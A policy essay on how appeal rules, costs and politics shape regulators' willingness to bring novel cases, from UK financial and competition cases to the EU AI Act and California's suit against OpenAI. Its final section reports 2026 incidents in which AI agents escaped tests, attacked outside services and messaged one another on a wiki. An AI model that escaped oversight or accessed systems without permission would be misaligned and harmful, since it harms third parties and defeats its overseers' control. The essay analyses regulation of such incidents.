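The FCA decides for itself whether a firm or individual has broken its rules, usually through a committee separate from the investigators. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can refer the matter to the Upper Tribunal within 28 days. In a reference, unlike an ordinary appeal, the tribunal hears the whole case again. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can consider any relevant evidence, even if the FCA did not have it. The FCA has to prove its case, and a fine does not take effect until the reference is over.

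In a disciplinary case, the tribunal decides what penalty is appropriate and can set a higher one than the FCA did. On other matters, such as a ban from the industry, it can send the decision back with findings that the FCA must follow. The committee's original reasoning matters much less than the competition authority's did in the phenytoin case. That helps the FCA if its first explanation was weak, but it also means the FCA cannot count on the tribunal to defer to its view of the facts.

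The FCA's predecessor lost a test case in 2012. It tried to fine John Pottage, a senior manager at the bank UBS, £100,000 for not starting a broad review of the bank's controls soon enough. No one accused him of dishonesty. The regulator wanted to establish how far managers must look for problems not shown in the reports they receive. The tribunal heard the evidence for itself and found that Pottage had acted reasonably, so he paid no fine.

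The FCA lost again in 2023, when the tribunal found it had not proved that any of three former employees of the Julius Baer banking group lacked integrity. The FCA had decided to ban them over payments to a man who had introduced business to the bank. This defeat concerned the evidence about three people, so it did less to limit the FCA's powers.

### The BlueCrest litigation

BlueCrest managed a hedge fund for outside investors and another for its own partners and staff. The FCA said BlueCrest had moved some of its best traders to the internal fund without dealing fairly with the conflict of interest. In December 2021, the FCA decided to fine BlueCrest £40.8 million and order it to pay investors compensation, which could have come to about $700 million. BlueCrest referred both decisions to the Upper Tribunal.

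The order to pay compensation was the new part. The 2000 Act lets the FCA set up compensation schemes for a whole industry, but only if consumers have suffered losses for which a court could give them a remedy. The FCA relied instead on its general power to impose requirements on a firm it has authorised. It often uses that power to stop a firm from taking on customers or moving money. BlueCrest argued that the FCA could not use this power to avoid the conditions on industry-wide schemes.

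The Upper Tribunal agreed with BlueCrest in 2023, but the Court of Appeal reversed the tribunal's ruling in 2024, holding that the FCA could order a single firm to pay compensation without first showing that each investor could have sued successfully. In 2025, BlueCrest agreed to pay investors about $101 million, and the FCA publicly censured the firm instead of fining it.

The investors received about a seventh of the amount the FCA had sought, almost four years after its decision, and the tribunal never held a full hearing on what BlueCrest had done. But the FCA kept the Court of Appeal's interpretation of its power, which it can rely on against other firms and might have lost if the litigation had continued. A regulator that has won a favourable precedent therefore has a reason to settle the case for less than it sought.

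### Old definitions and AI products

The financial cases suggest that a broad old definition can cover a new technology. The courts in LBRY and Block Earner looked at what customers paid and what they expected in return, and did not let the novelty of the product decide the case. A regulator could similarly argue that an AI system that recommends investments gives financial advice, whatever its developer calls it. The Finder case shows how much the outcome can depend on a single word in the definition.

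The Westpac case shows the risk of laws that require a company to make an assessment without specifying how. ASIC thought the bank's automated system used poor information, but the statute largely let the bank choose what information to use. A law that requires an AI developer to "assess" a model's risks could leave the developer similar freedom unless it also sets a standard for the assessment.

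Banks depend on their regulator more than most AI developers do. A bank needs a licence, must report many of its own breaches and will deal with the same officials for years. This gives the regulator information and makes a bank more willing to settle, though Westpac still fought its case. Most AI developers need no licence to release a model, and the FCA could not use its BlueCrest power against a developer it had not authorised.

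Crypto companies are a closer comparison, because Block Earner and Coinbase disputed whether they had to register or hold a licence at all. A company in that position has less goodwill to protect than a bank, and losing may force it to change or close its main business, so it has more reason to appeal as far as it can.

A financial regulator can still regulate some uses of AI through the firms it licenses. If a bank used a developer's model to approve loans and the model did not account for evidence that borrowers could not repay, the regulator could take action against the bank. The bank would then have to change the model, replace it or defend its use in court, and the developer might lose a customer even though it was not a defendant.

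## Whether agencies hold back after losing

ASIC dropped its "why not litigate?" policy in 2021, yet it opened more than twice as many investigations in 2024–25 as in 2020–21. An agency's stated appetite for risk can therefore differ from its conduct. A fall in cases after a defeat would not prove that the defeat had deterred the agency, because it might also have run short of staff, received new political instructions or learned that its cases were weak. Comparing countries, or the periods before and after a rule change, can help separate these causes.

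### What agencies and lawyers say

For its 2016 report *The UK competition regime*, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, interviewed lawyers and others who dealt with British competition authorities. Many thought that companies that lost a case had strong incentives to litigate, and that this could make the authorities risk-averse. One called Britain the best jurisdiction in the world to defend a competition case in.

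The auditors are a more reliable source on the CMA's fears than the agency is, because they had no reason to exaggerate them. But they were reporting opinions, and lawyers mostly see the cases an agency brings, not those it drops. The interviewees also gave other explanations for the low number of cases. Competition Act investigations have no statutory deadline, so work with a deadline can take priority. Some interviewees thought the CMA's staff gave these investigations less attention than two large inquiries into energy and banking.

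Three years later, CMA chair Tyrie (2019) wrote to the business secretary proposing to replace merits appeals under the Competition Act with judicial review or appeals on a fixed list of grounds. He wrote that the CMA had to plan every case as if it would go through the courts, even though some companies settled. Hearings that took a day or two in the tribunal's early years now often lasted four weeks or more, while hearings at the EU's General Court often took less than a day.

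Tyrie also gave a political reason for the CMA's caution. He wrote that Parliament and the public expected it to pursue a case only once it had "a high degree of confidence" of success. Lighter review would help more cases meet that expectation, but losing would still be politically damaging.

An agency that wants more power has a reason to say it is hampered. Oxera's *Are competition appeals taking too long?* notes that the CMA asked for weaker appeals while seeking the power to fine individuals. An academic writing for the Centre for Competition Policy (2019) argued that the CMA's internal checks were not independent enough to justify limiting appeals to judicial review.

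Tyrie's chapter on court review does not name a case that the CMA dropped for fear of an appeal, so it is better evidence of delay and expense than of abandoned cases. An agency could hardly publish a list of abandoned cases, because that would tell companies which conduct it was afraid to challenge. In Walker's survey, American officials admitted reading statutes more aggressively when they expected courts to defer to them. This is more direct evidence, but the survey was about writing rules, not suing companies.

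### What the case counts show

The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), the CMA's predecessor, suffered two prominent defeats. In May 2010, its criminal case against current and former British Airways executives collapsed because of the OFT's own procedural failings. In December 2011, the Competition Appeal Tribunal set aside the OFT's decision on tobacco prices.

The number of decisions a year did not fall afterwards. The National Audit Office counted 43 decisions by the OFT in the ten years to March 2010 and 24 by the OFT and CMA from then until 2015, or about four a year in both periods. Decisions that found a breach rose from 2.6 to 3.6 a year, but five of the later ones concerned Mercedes-Benz, and counting those as one case would remove nearly all of the increase.

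The CMA retreated after losing a criminal trial in 2015. A jury acquitted two directors accused of fixing the price of steel water tanks, because the CMA could not persuade it that they had acted dishonestly. The agency then dropped two of its three remaining cases under the same law before trial. This may not have been a chilling effect, which occurs only when the abandoned action was justified. The CMA may have learned that its evidence of dishonesty was too weak. The remaining cases had also lost much of their value as precedents, since Parliament had removed the dishonesty requirement for later conduct.

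The CMA made six decisions finding a breach or accepting commitments in 2025 and none in 2024, according to Macfarlanes' *UK And EU Competition Law And Policy* (2026), which puts the long-term average at about six a year. Commitments are binding promises that a company makes to end an investigation, without the agency deciding whether the company broke the law. Most of the 2025 decisions ended old investigations, and the CMA opened only one new competition case that year. New cases are a better guide to an agency's current willingness to act, because decisions reflect choices it made years earlier.

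Fuller figures exist for regulated sectors such as telecoms, energy and finance, where the CMA shares its Competition Act powers with eight other regulators. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) gives these totals for years ending in March:

| Year | Opened | Breach found | Commitments | Closed without full resolution | Appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
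| 2020–21 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2021–22 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022–23 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023–24 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025–26 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Over seven years, the authorities opened 24 cases and found a breach in nine, and companies appealed only once. Appeals in these sectors are therefore rarer than the complaints about them might suggest. But the authorities may have kept the number down by choosing safe cases and accepting commitments, and the same kind of selection makes high win rates misleading. Any cases they did not pursue because of the risk of appeal could be among the eight they closed without a full resolution, or among the complaints they never investigated.

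The evidence from privacy regulators is thinner. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced three new inquiries in 2025, but one year of data cannot show whether lawsuits made it cautious. Italy's Garante kept pursuing AI companies after losing to OpenAI, but its fine on Character.AI was about 1% of the annulled OpenAI fine. Australia's regulator stopped pursuing Clearview after largely winning, so an agency can also hold back without losing.

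### Comparing Britain with its neighbours

In 2014, the German competition authority concluded nearly six times as many cases as the British authorities, and the French authority concluded about four times as many. The three countries had economies of similar size and devoted similar resources to enforcement. British fines from 2012 to 2014 came to £65 million, compared with almost £1.4 billion in Germany.

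These figures fit the theory that long merits appeals discourage British regulators. They also fit the other explanations the National Audit Office heard, and it warned that legal and economic differences make such comparisons unreliable.

FTI Consulting's *UK Competition Enforcement, Public and Private* (2026) updated the comparison and found that Britain had narrowed the gap in the number of decisions by 2024, but largely because Germany was making fewer. British fines from 2018 to 2023 came to £180 million, less than a twentieth of the French total. The true gap in fines is somewhat smaller, because the CMA does not count fines under appeal.

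FTI also found that the CMA had never fined one of the largest digital companies for a cartel or an abuse of dominance. The European Commission and national authorities in Europe had fined those companies more than €11 billion since 2019. This comparison is the most suggestive evidence on novel cases, because the companies can afford long appeals and the theories against them are often new. But the Commission handled many of the largest cases affecting Britain until the end of 2020, and the CMA has since gained separate powers over digital companies.

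The Commission did not slow down after its final defeat over Intel's rebates in October 2024. Macfarlanes counted ten Commission decisions in competition cases in 2024 and ten in 2025. Three of the 2025 decisions concerned abuse of dominance, the part of the law at issue in the Intel case. That was down from seven in 2024 but slightly above the 15-year average. Most of the investigations behind these decisions began before the defeat, so any effect on new cases would take longer to appear.

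### Two changes in the rules

Parliament moved appeals against Ofcom's telecoms decisions to judicial review in 2017. A supporter of the bill argued that the old standard of review produced very long and costly appeals, which the largest operators could afford (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Economy Bill*, 2017). If those appeals had held Ofcom back, it should have made more or bolder decisions after the change.

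Ofcom's record before 2017 gives reason to expect only a modest effect. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills estimated that companies appealed about one in eight of its decisions between 2008 and 2012. They appealed more often when the stakes were high, with seven appeals over telecoms price controls in a period when Ofcom made nine such decisions. But Ofcom usually defended its decisions well. DCMS's *Ofcom Appeals* (2016), the government's assessment of the planned change, counted 24 appeals between 2011 and April 2016:

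| Result | Appeals |
|---|---|
| Ofcom's decision upheld in full | 9 |
| Mixed result | 5 |
| Withdrawn | 4 |
| Unfinished or on hold | 6 |
| Ofcom lost completely | 0 |

The department's legal advisers identified only four Ofcom decisions since 2007 that might have turned out differently under judicial review, and all four concerned price controls. The change was likely to reduce the length and cost of an appeal (T and K in the earlier formula) more than it raised the chance of winning (p).

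The government decided in advance not to review the 2017 change. A count of later appeals would be hard to interpret, because DCMS expected a temporary increase while companies tested the new standard. The number of Ofcom's decisions is also a poor measure of its willingness to risk an appeal, since it has to review telecoms markets regularly whether or not it expects a challenge. A better test would compare how far Ofcom's price controls before and after 2017 departed from what the companies wanted. It could use Ofcom's Competition Act cases as a control, because merits appeals still apply to them. Without such a comparison, the 2017 change is not good evidence either way on whether agencies hold back.

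The CMA's consumer protection work changed more visibly. Until April 2025, it had to sue a company that broke consumer law. Cooley's *UK Competition and Consumer Regulator Sets Key Regulatory Priorities for 2026* (2026) explains that it can now investigate and impose fines itself. Arnold & Porter's *Moving at pace* reports that in the first 14 months, the CMA opened investigations into 14 businesses and settled with two others. It fined one company £4.2 million for adding charges late in a purchase and another £720,000 for charging customers who had not opted out.

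A burst of activity followed the move from the court model to the administrative model, but this is weak evidence about regulators' willingness to bring novel cases. The CMA published guidance before it opened its first investigations in November 2025, and it chose conduct it considered clearly unlawful. Consumer protection was also one of its main priorities, so it might have brought more cases even under the old procedure.

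### Changing the case instead of dropping it

An agency worried about losing has several options between a full case and no case. They differ in how much they leave undecided.

| Response | Example | What happens to a new legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Build a thicker file | The CMA added independent decision panels after the OFT's defeats | A court can still answer it |
| Narrow the theory | The Commission left rebates out of its second Intel decision | A court answers only part of it |
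| Impose lower fines | The OFT revised its guidance after the tribunal cut some construction fines by 80% to 94% | A court can still answer it |
| Choose clearer or smaller targets | The CMA's first consumer fines | It stays open |
| Use a different power | Authorities in regulated sectors chose regulatory powers over the Competition Act three times in seven years | It stays open under the Competition Act |
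| Settle | The CMA's case about collusion in government bonds | The agency answers it, but no court does |
| Accept commitments | Ofgem's case against a gas network | Nobody answers it |
| Issue guidance or warnings | The CMA sent 209 warning and advisory letters in 2025–26 | The agency gives its view, which does not bind a court |

Ofgem, the energy regulator, suspected that Scotia Gas Networks was shutting out competitors by refusing to take over high-pressure connections they had built. The company offered commitments to publish and follow a process for assessing such connections. Ofgem accepted them in December 2025, 21 months after opening the case, without deciding whether the old policy was unlawful. Competitors got better access, but another network could still argue that the same refusal was legal.

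The CMA used commitments in a larger case about information-sharing between housebuilders, who paid £100 million towards affordable housing. Macfarlanes noted that the case involved information exchanged between direct competitors, and saw the result as a sign that the CMA preferred solving problems to pursuing large fines. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records £130 million of voluntary payments by companies and £78 million of fines that year. There had been no voluntary payments in the previous three years.

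Fear of appeals may not have caused this marked shift towards negotiation. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the agency sometimes used guidance, letters, commitments and settlements because they produced results faster. An agency might prefer a quick result even if it were certain to win in court.

Preparing each case more thoroughly in case of an appeal can reduce the number of cases an agency brings, even if it never decides to avoid a particular one. In an invented example, an agency with £20 million a year can bring five cases if each costs £4 million. If it expects every company to appeal and spends £5 million preparing each case, it can bring only four. The agency can't afford the fifth case because it expects appeals. Researchers would probably not detect this effect from interviews or published case lists.

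Some agencies try to change the legal test. In 2024, the Commission published draft guidelines that would let it presume some conduct by dominant companies was harmful, without a detailed economic analysis. It planned to finish them in 2025 but did not. Macfarlanes suggested that the Intel defeat, which made the presumptions easier to challenge, might be one reason for the delay.

### Agencies that tried again

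Several agencies have pursued the same companies again after losing. The CMA fined Pfizer and Flynn again over phenytoin, and the Commission fined Intel again on narrower grounds. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) refiled its complaint against Facebook within two months of a dismissal. Britain's Information Commissioner and Australia's ASIC appealed after losing to Clearview and Block Earner respectively, and both won rulings that also affect other companies.

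In the steel tanks case, by contrast, the CMA continued a civil investigation into the same cartel after the acquittals. There it did not have to prove dishonesty or convince a jury. An agency that loses under one law may therefore pursue the same conduct through a different procedure.

The CMA also kept using its theory about unfair drug prices while the phenytoin case was unresolved. In 2021, three years after the tribunal first ruled against it, the agency fined the suppliers of thyroid and hydrocortisone drugs. The courts have since upheld £99 million of fines in the thyroid case.

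These examples show that agencies don't always give up when they lose. They are weaker evidence of how many cases agencies never start. An agency that tries again already has most of the evidence and a judgment explaining what went wrong, so the second attempt costs less than a new case. It may also want to repair its reputation. The public can see every repeated case, but agencies rarely announce a decision not to open one.

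### Money and staff

An agency that lacks resources can look timid. In 2015, the CMA had 16% of its front-line competition staff working on the energy and banking inquiries. It was also competing with better-paying regulators for specialists. The government had given it an extra £12 million for 2014–15, of which it spent about £2.2 million on higher pay and recruitment.

The extra money did not quickly produce more decisions, partly because investigations take years. By December 2015, the CMA had 12 competition cases under way. According to St John's Chambers' *UK competition authorities step up* (2018), its chair, David Currie, said a year later that enforcement had already increased. The test for Competition Act appeals had not changed, so money, leadership and criticism from the auditors could increase enforcement even while appeals on the merits remained available.

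A lack of money is a less convincing explanation for why the CMA had only one new competition case in 2025. It employed around 1,000 people and reported that it had stayed well within its budget for 2025–26. It could have spent more on competition cases but gave priority to other work.

### Political direction

In January 2025, the British government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive. That May, it told the agency in a formal statement of priorities to support economic growth. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Competition Update* (2026) links both events to the CMA's less interventionist approach to global mergers. Gurr later wrote that the agency had changed its mix of work to reflect "an explicit pro-growth mindset".

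Mergers help to separate political pressure from fear of appeals, because companies can challenge the CMA's merger decisions only by judicial review, not by an appeal on the merits. The CMA became less active in both mergers and competition cases. If merits appeals were the main reason for its caution, its activity should have fallen more in competition cases. Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers* reports only four decisions after in-depth merger investigations in 2025–26, and a sharp fall since 2022–23 in the share of deals that reached a formal meeting about serious concerns. Companies notified fewer mergers than usual, but that does not explain the lower share.

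The CMA also took longer than planned to propose conduct rules for Google and Apple after designating them under its new digital powers in October 2025. Designations and conduct rules under these powers are subject to judicial review. The CMA did not explain the delay, which may have been due to its workload. Together with the fall in merger cases, the delay suggests that political direction influenced the CMA more than the standard of review did in 2025. But political direction does not easily explain why the CMA made no competition decisions in 2024, before the government replaced its chair.

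Politics and the risk of appeal can also reinforce each other. A government that wants fewer burdens on business is likely to be less forgiving when an agency spends years on a case and loses. In the formula, this pressure raises R, the harm from losing, even if the tribunal's test and the costs rules stay the same.

One novel AI case in the United States was undone for political reasons, without any appeal. In September 2024, the FTC brought a complaint against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. The FTC's theory was that customers could deceive people with a feature that generated testimonials and reviews. Rytr agreed to a settlement order, which became final later that year, so no court ruled on the theory.

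President Trump told the FTC in his July 2025 AI Action Plan to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025 because, it said, the original complaint had not met the requirements of the law and the order held back innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action to carry out the plan.

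The commissioners' legal objection predated the plan. *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) notes that Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it cancelled the order, had dissented from the original case. The change in control of the agency therefore mattered at least as much as the instruction from the White House. Rytr did not need to win in court or recover its costs. The settlement had spared the FTC the risk of an appeal, but it also left the agency with no judgment to protect its legal theory from the next commissioners.

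## What the rules mean for the first cases against frontier AI developers

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rytr ended without a court ruling, and no court appears to have ruled yet on whether a frontier developer kept its models under proper control. The first such ruling may come from the EU courts, if the European Commission acts under the AI Act, or from a court in San Francisco, where California is suing OpenAI. Both regulators are responding to AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026, but each regulator will face different rules on review, costs and delay.

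### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act follows the administrative model, with the Commission acting through its AI Office. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over a model. They must also keep their models secure and report serious incidents.

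| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | A need for the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test a model, with access to its source code | Insufficient information, or concern about a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request safety measures, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A measure that is necessary and appropriate, plus an evaluation if it requires the provider to reduce a systemic risk |
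| 101 | Impose a fine | An intentional or negligent breach |

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion of turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For one with €300 million, the limit would be €15 million, because 3% is only €9 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same limit to a breach of a safety duty and to an incomplete answer to a request for information.

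Evaluations under Article 92 could reduce the European Commission's dependence on what developers tell it. Under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and for the same access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal how officials tested the model. But a test in December may not explain how a different version of the model behaved in July.

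Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the Commission's file. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. This limit should prevent the huge volumes of paper common in British merits appeals, although a developer that loses may argue that 50 pages were too few for a fair defence in a complex case.

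The Commission can also end a case without a fine. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further reason to act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law. As in competition cases, such a deal would leave the legal question open.

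### How the courts would review fines and restrictions

Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, but not over orders restricting a model. The courts would review those orders only for legality and apply the manifest error test to complex technical judgments.

Suppose the Commission fined a developer €400 million and barred it from selling a model until it improved its testing environment. If the General Court thought the fine was too high, it could reduce it to, say, €150 million. If the court thought the ban went too far because cutting the model off from the internet would have been enough, it could not order that instead, and would have to annul the ban and leave the Commission to decide again. The Commission therefore has a reason to divide a restriction into separate parts, so that one can survive if the court annuls another.

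Article 93 of the EU AI Act creates further risks for the Commission. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but after a model's dangerous escape it may want to act before it has evaluated the model. The provision on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention an evaluation. The most severe measure therefore has fewer written conditions than a milder one, and a developer could argue that the legislators cannot have intended this.

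The Commission's procedural regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. They let the Commission adopt detailed procedural rules, but a developer could argue that a power to block a product is more than procedure. The Commission could reply that it has only set out how to use its existing power to restrict a model. The Commission should expect judges to take the developer's objection seriously, because the General Court annulled its supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok on the ground that it had used the wrong kind of legal act.

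### The first requests and the AI Office's staff

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. The Commission asked, among other things, whether the attacks had affected any organisation based in the EU. Stanciuc reported in early December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

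Some possible charges concern reporting. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that both companies told the Commission about the summer attacks before the public learned of them. OpenAI was less prompt about two earlier incidents. In May, its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report on this incident, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

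In the other incident, OpenAI's agents spent two months on a disused German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that a Commission spokesperson would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

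The AI Office has few people for cases of this size. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures may overlap. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. For comparison, Qualcomm's main law firm billed for 19 people in a single appeal against the Commission. Long, simultaneous cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the AI Office with little time to supervise anyone else.

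### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it was a stretch to say that an agent that escapes from a test has been put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

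The comparison explains why someone should regulate such escapes, but the European Commission still has to show that the AI Act covers them. In *Illumina/Grail*, the Court of Justice refused to fill a gap in the merger rules, and it would not defer to the Commission in a case about what the AI Act means either. The Commission has also said in its public guidance that the Act does not cover research and development before release.

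The Commission has better arguments than the virus comparison. It told Soares that duties to manage systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run. Once a company has put a model on the EU market, the Commission can ask whether the company managed the model's risks properly during development. The Commission's case would therefore be stronger if it concerned a model that EU customers could buy. Stan reported that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of two models in the Hugging Face attack.

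OpenAI could point to the other model, a research model it used only internally. That model had the largest confirmed role in the attack, according to the company's technical report, which Andrš (2026) quotes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The dispute over it is about what counts as putting AI into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act's definition includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union", and concludes that the Act arguably covers AI that a company uses internally, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. On his reading, testing before internal use begins remains exempt.

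This reading helps the Commission only if OpenAI had moved from testing the model to using it. The company could argue that the attack happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, which is a test by any ordinary meaning, and that the research took place outside the EU. The Commission might rely on an exception in Article 2(8) for testing "in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory to gather data, which does not obviously describe an accident.

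The Act's preamble says the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer can cite this exemption in its defence, but if its agent reads strangers' private data on a hacked server, the Commission can argue that the agent has affected their rights. The preamble does not bind a court as an article would, but judges often use it to interpret unclear wording.

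OpenAI and Anthropic could also object to being fined for the attacks they disclosed in July, which happened before the Commission could fine anyone under Article 101. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of an offence. The Commission could avoid this objection by charging only failures that continued after 2 August, such as leaving a faulty risk assessment uncorrected.

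On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better argument about the tests themselves, while the Commission seems to have the better one about continuing duties for models on sale. Neither side seems to have a clearly better argument about reporting duties. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the Act may not require reports of future incidents.

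### Why an incomplete reply is an easier charge

The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by charging a company with giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. It would compare the answer with internal documents and would not have to prove that the company's safeguards were inadequate. The answer would also date from after 2 August 2026, which would remove the objection about timing.

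To use invented figures, suppose the Commission has a 60% chance of proving that the Act covers an escape, a 70% chance of overcoming the objection about timing and an 80% chance of proving that the safeguards were inadequate. If these chances are independent, it has a 34% chance of winning on all three. A charge over an incomplete answer might need only a valid request (95%) and proof of the omission (85%), which would give the Commission an 81% chance on the same assumption.

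The Commission has brought this kind of case before. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In 2017, the Commission found that Facebook staff had known this was possible and fined the company €110 million. Facebook admitted the breach and gave up its rights to see the file and to have a hearing. The fine did not affect the merger's approval. A fine on an AI developer for an incomplete answer would similarly leave its testing methods unchanged.

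Procedural charges can still fail. In 2016, the Court of Justice annulled the European Commission's demands for information from cement makers because the Commission had not explained clearly enough what it suspected. Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose and the information the Commission wants. A developer charged with leaving something out could argue that the request was vague.

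The Commission titled its August requests "Simple request for information". In competition cases, a company can decline to answer a simple request without a penalty, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The AI Act requires providers to answer and allows fines if they don't. However, the request itself only has to mention fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so a false answer would be easier to punish than a failure to answer.

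The legal question about testing could also come up again in a procedural case, as the question of jurisdiction did when the Commission withdrew its fine on Illumina. A developer with models on the EU market is less likely to escape a fine this way, because the Commission can clearly ask whether the developer complies with the Act. The developer would have a better chance if the Commission asked only about a model that the Act did not cover.

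### California's case against OpenAI

California does not have to show that OpenAI released its agents or put them into service, because neither the state's unfair competition law nor its public nuisance law exempts research. A judge of the San Francisco Superior Court will probably decide the case without a jury, and will not defer to the attorney general on the law or the facts. If OpenAI appeals, the higher court will decide legal questions for itself but will generally accept factual findings supported by substantial evidence, so a win at trial on the facts would be fairly secure.

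The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the total could reach $200,000. If it counted each unauthorised action by an agent, and there had been 100,000 of them, the total could reach $250 million. California courts have accepted large counts. In 2022, an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each of many thousands of communications. OpenAI would have more to gain from appealing the number of violations than the amount per violation.

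The public nuisance claim is more unusual. Local governments in California used the same law against former makers of lead paint in a case begun in 2000. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint. An appeals court narrowed the order in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A novel theory can therefore survive on appeal in California but take almost 20 years to produce money.

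Neither side is likely to recover its lawyers' fees. If OpenAI spent $50 million on its defence and won, California would owe it only a tiny part of that sum. The state's own spending, the delay and the harm from a bad precedent are larger risks than having to pay the developer's costs.

The first ruling could come from a legal nonprofit's separate lawsuit against OpenAI in the same court, which alleges that the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the claim completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. The law generally requires someone to have knowingly accessed a computer without permission, so the court may have to decide when a company is responsible for what its agents knew or did. The nonprofit has its own priorities, and it might win a ruling that helps the attorney general or lose on a point the state would have argued better.

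### State AI laws and bills in Congress

California also has a law specifically for frontier developers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish and follow safety plans and to report certain incidents. Large developers also have to assess catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally, which makes the law's scope clearer than the AI Act's. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Even with weak evidence that a model is dangerous, it could still win by showing that the developer had not followed its own published plan.

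SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. Its duty to report a loss of control applies when the incident causes death or bodily injury, and its other categories are narrow. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". These limits may help explain why California turned to older and broader laws.

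New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states use the court model. These penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue, but the company might still appeal because a ruling on what its safety plan required could affect how it develops every later model.

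Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. One bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). In any such bill, the wording on court review could matter as much as the power it grants. If Congress sets no special rule for review, a developer can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would interpret the law for themselves, but they would ask only whether the department's judgment about the danger was reasonable and properly explained.

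Congress could also decide which court hears the challenge, how soon the developer must file it and whether the shutdown continues in the meantime. For novel cases, a bill that sent challenges straight to a federal appeals court, with a deadline for a ruling, would be better than one that let the developer choose among dozens of trial courts. It would reduce delay for both sides.

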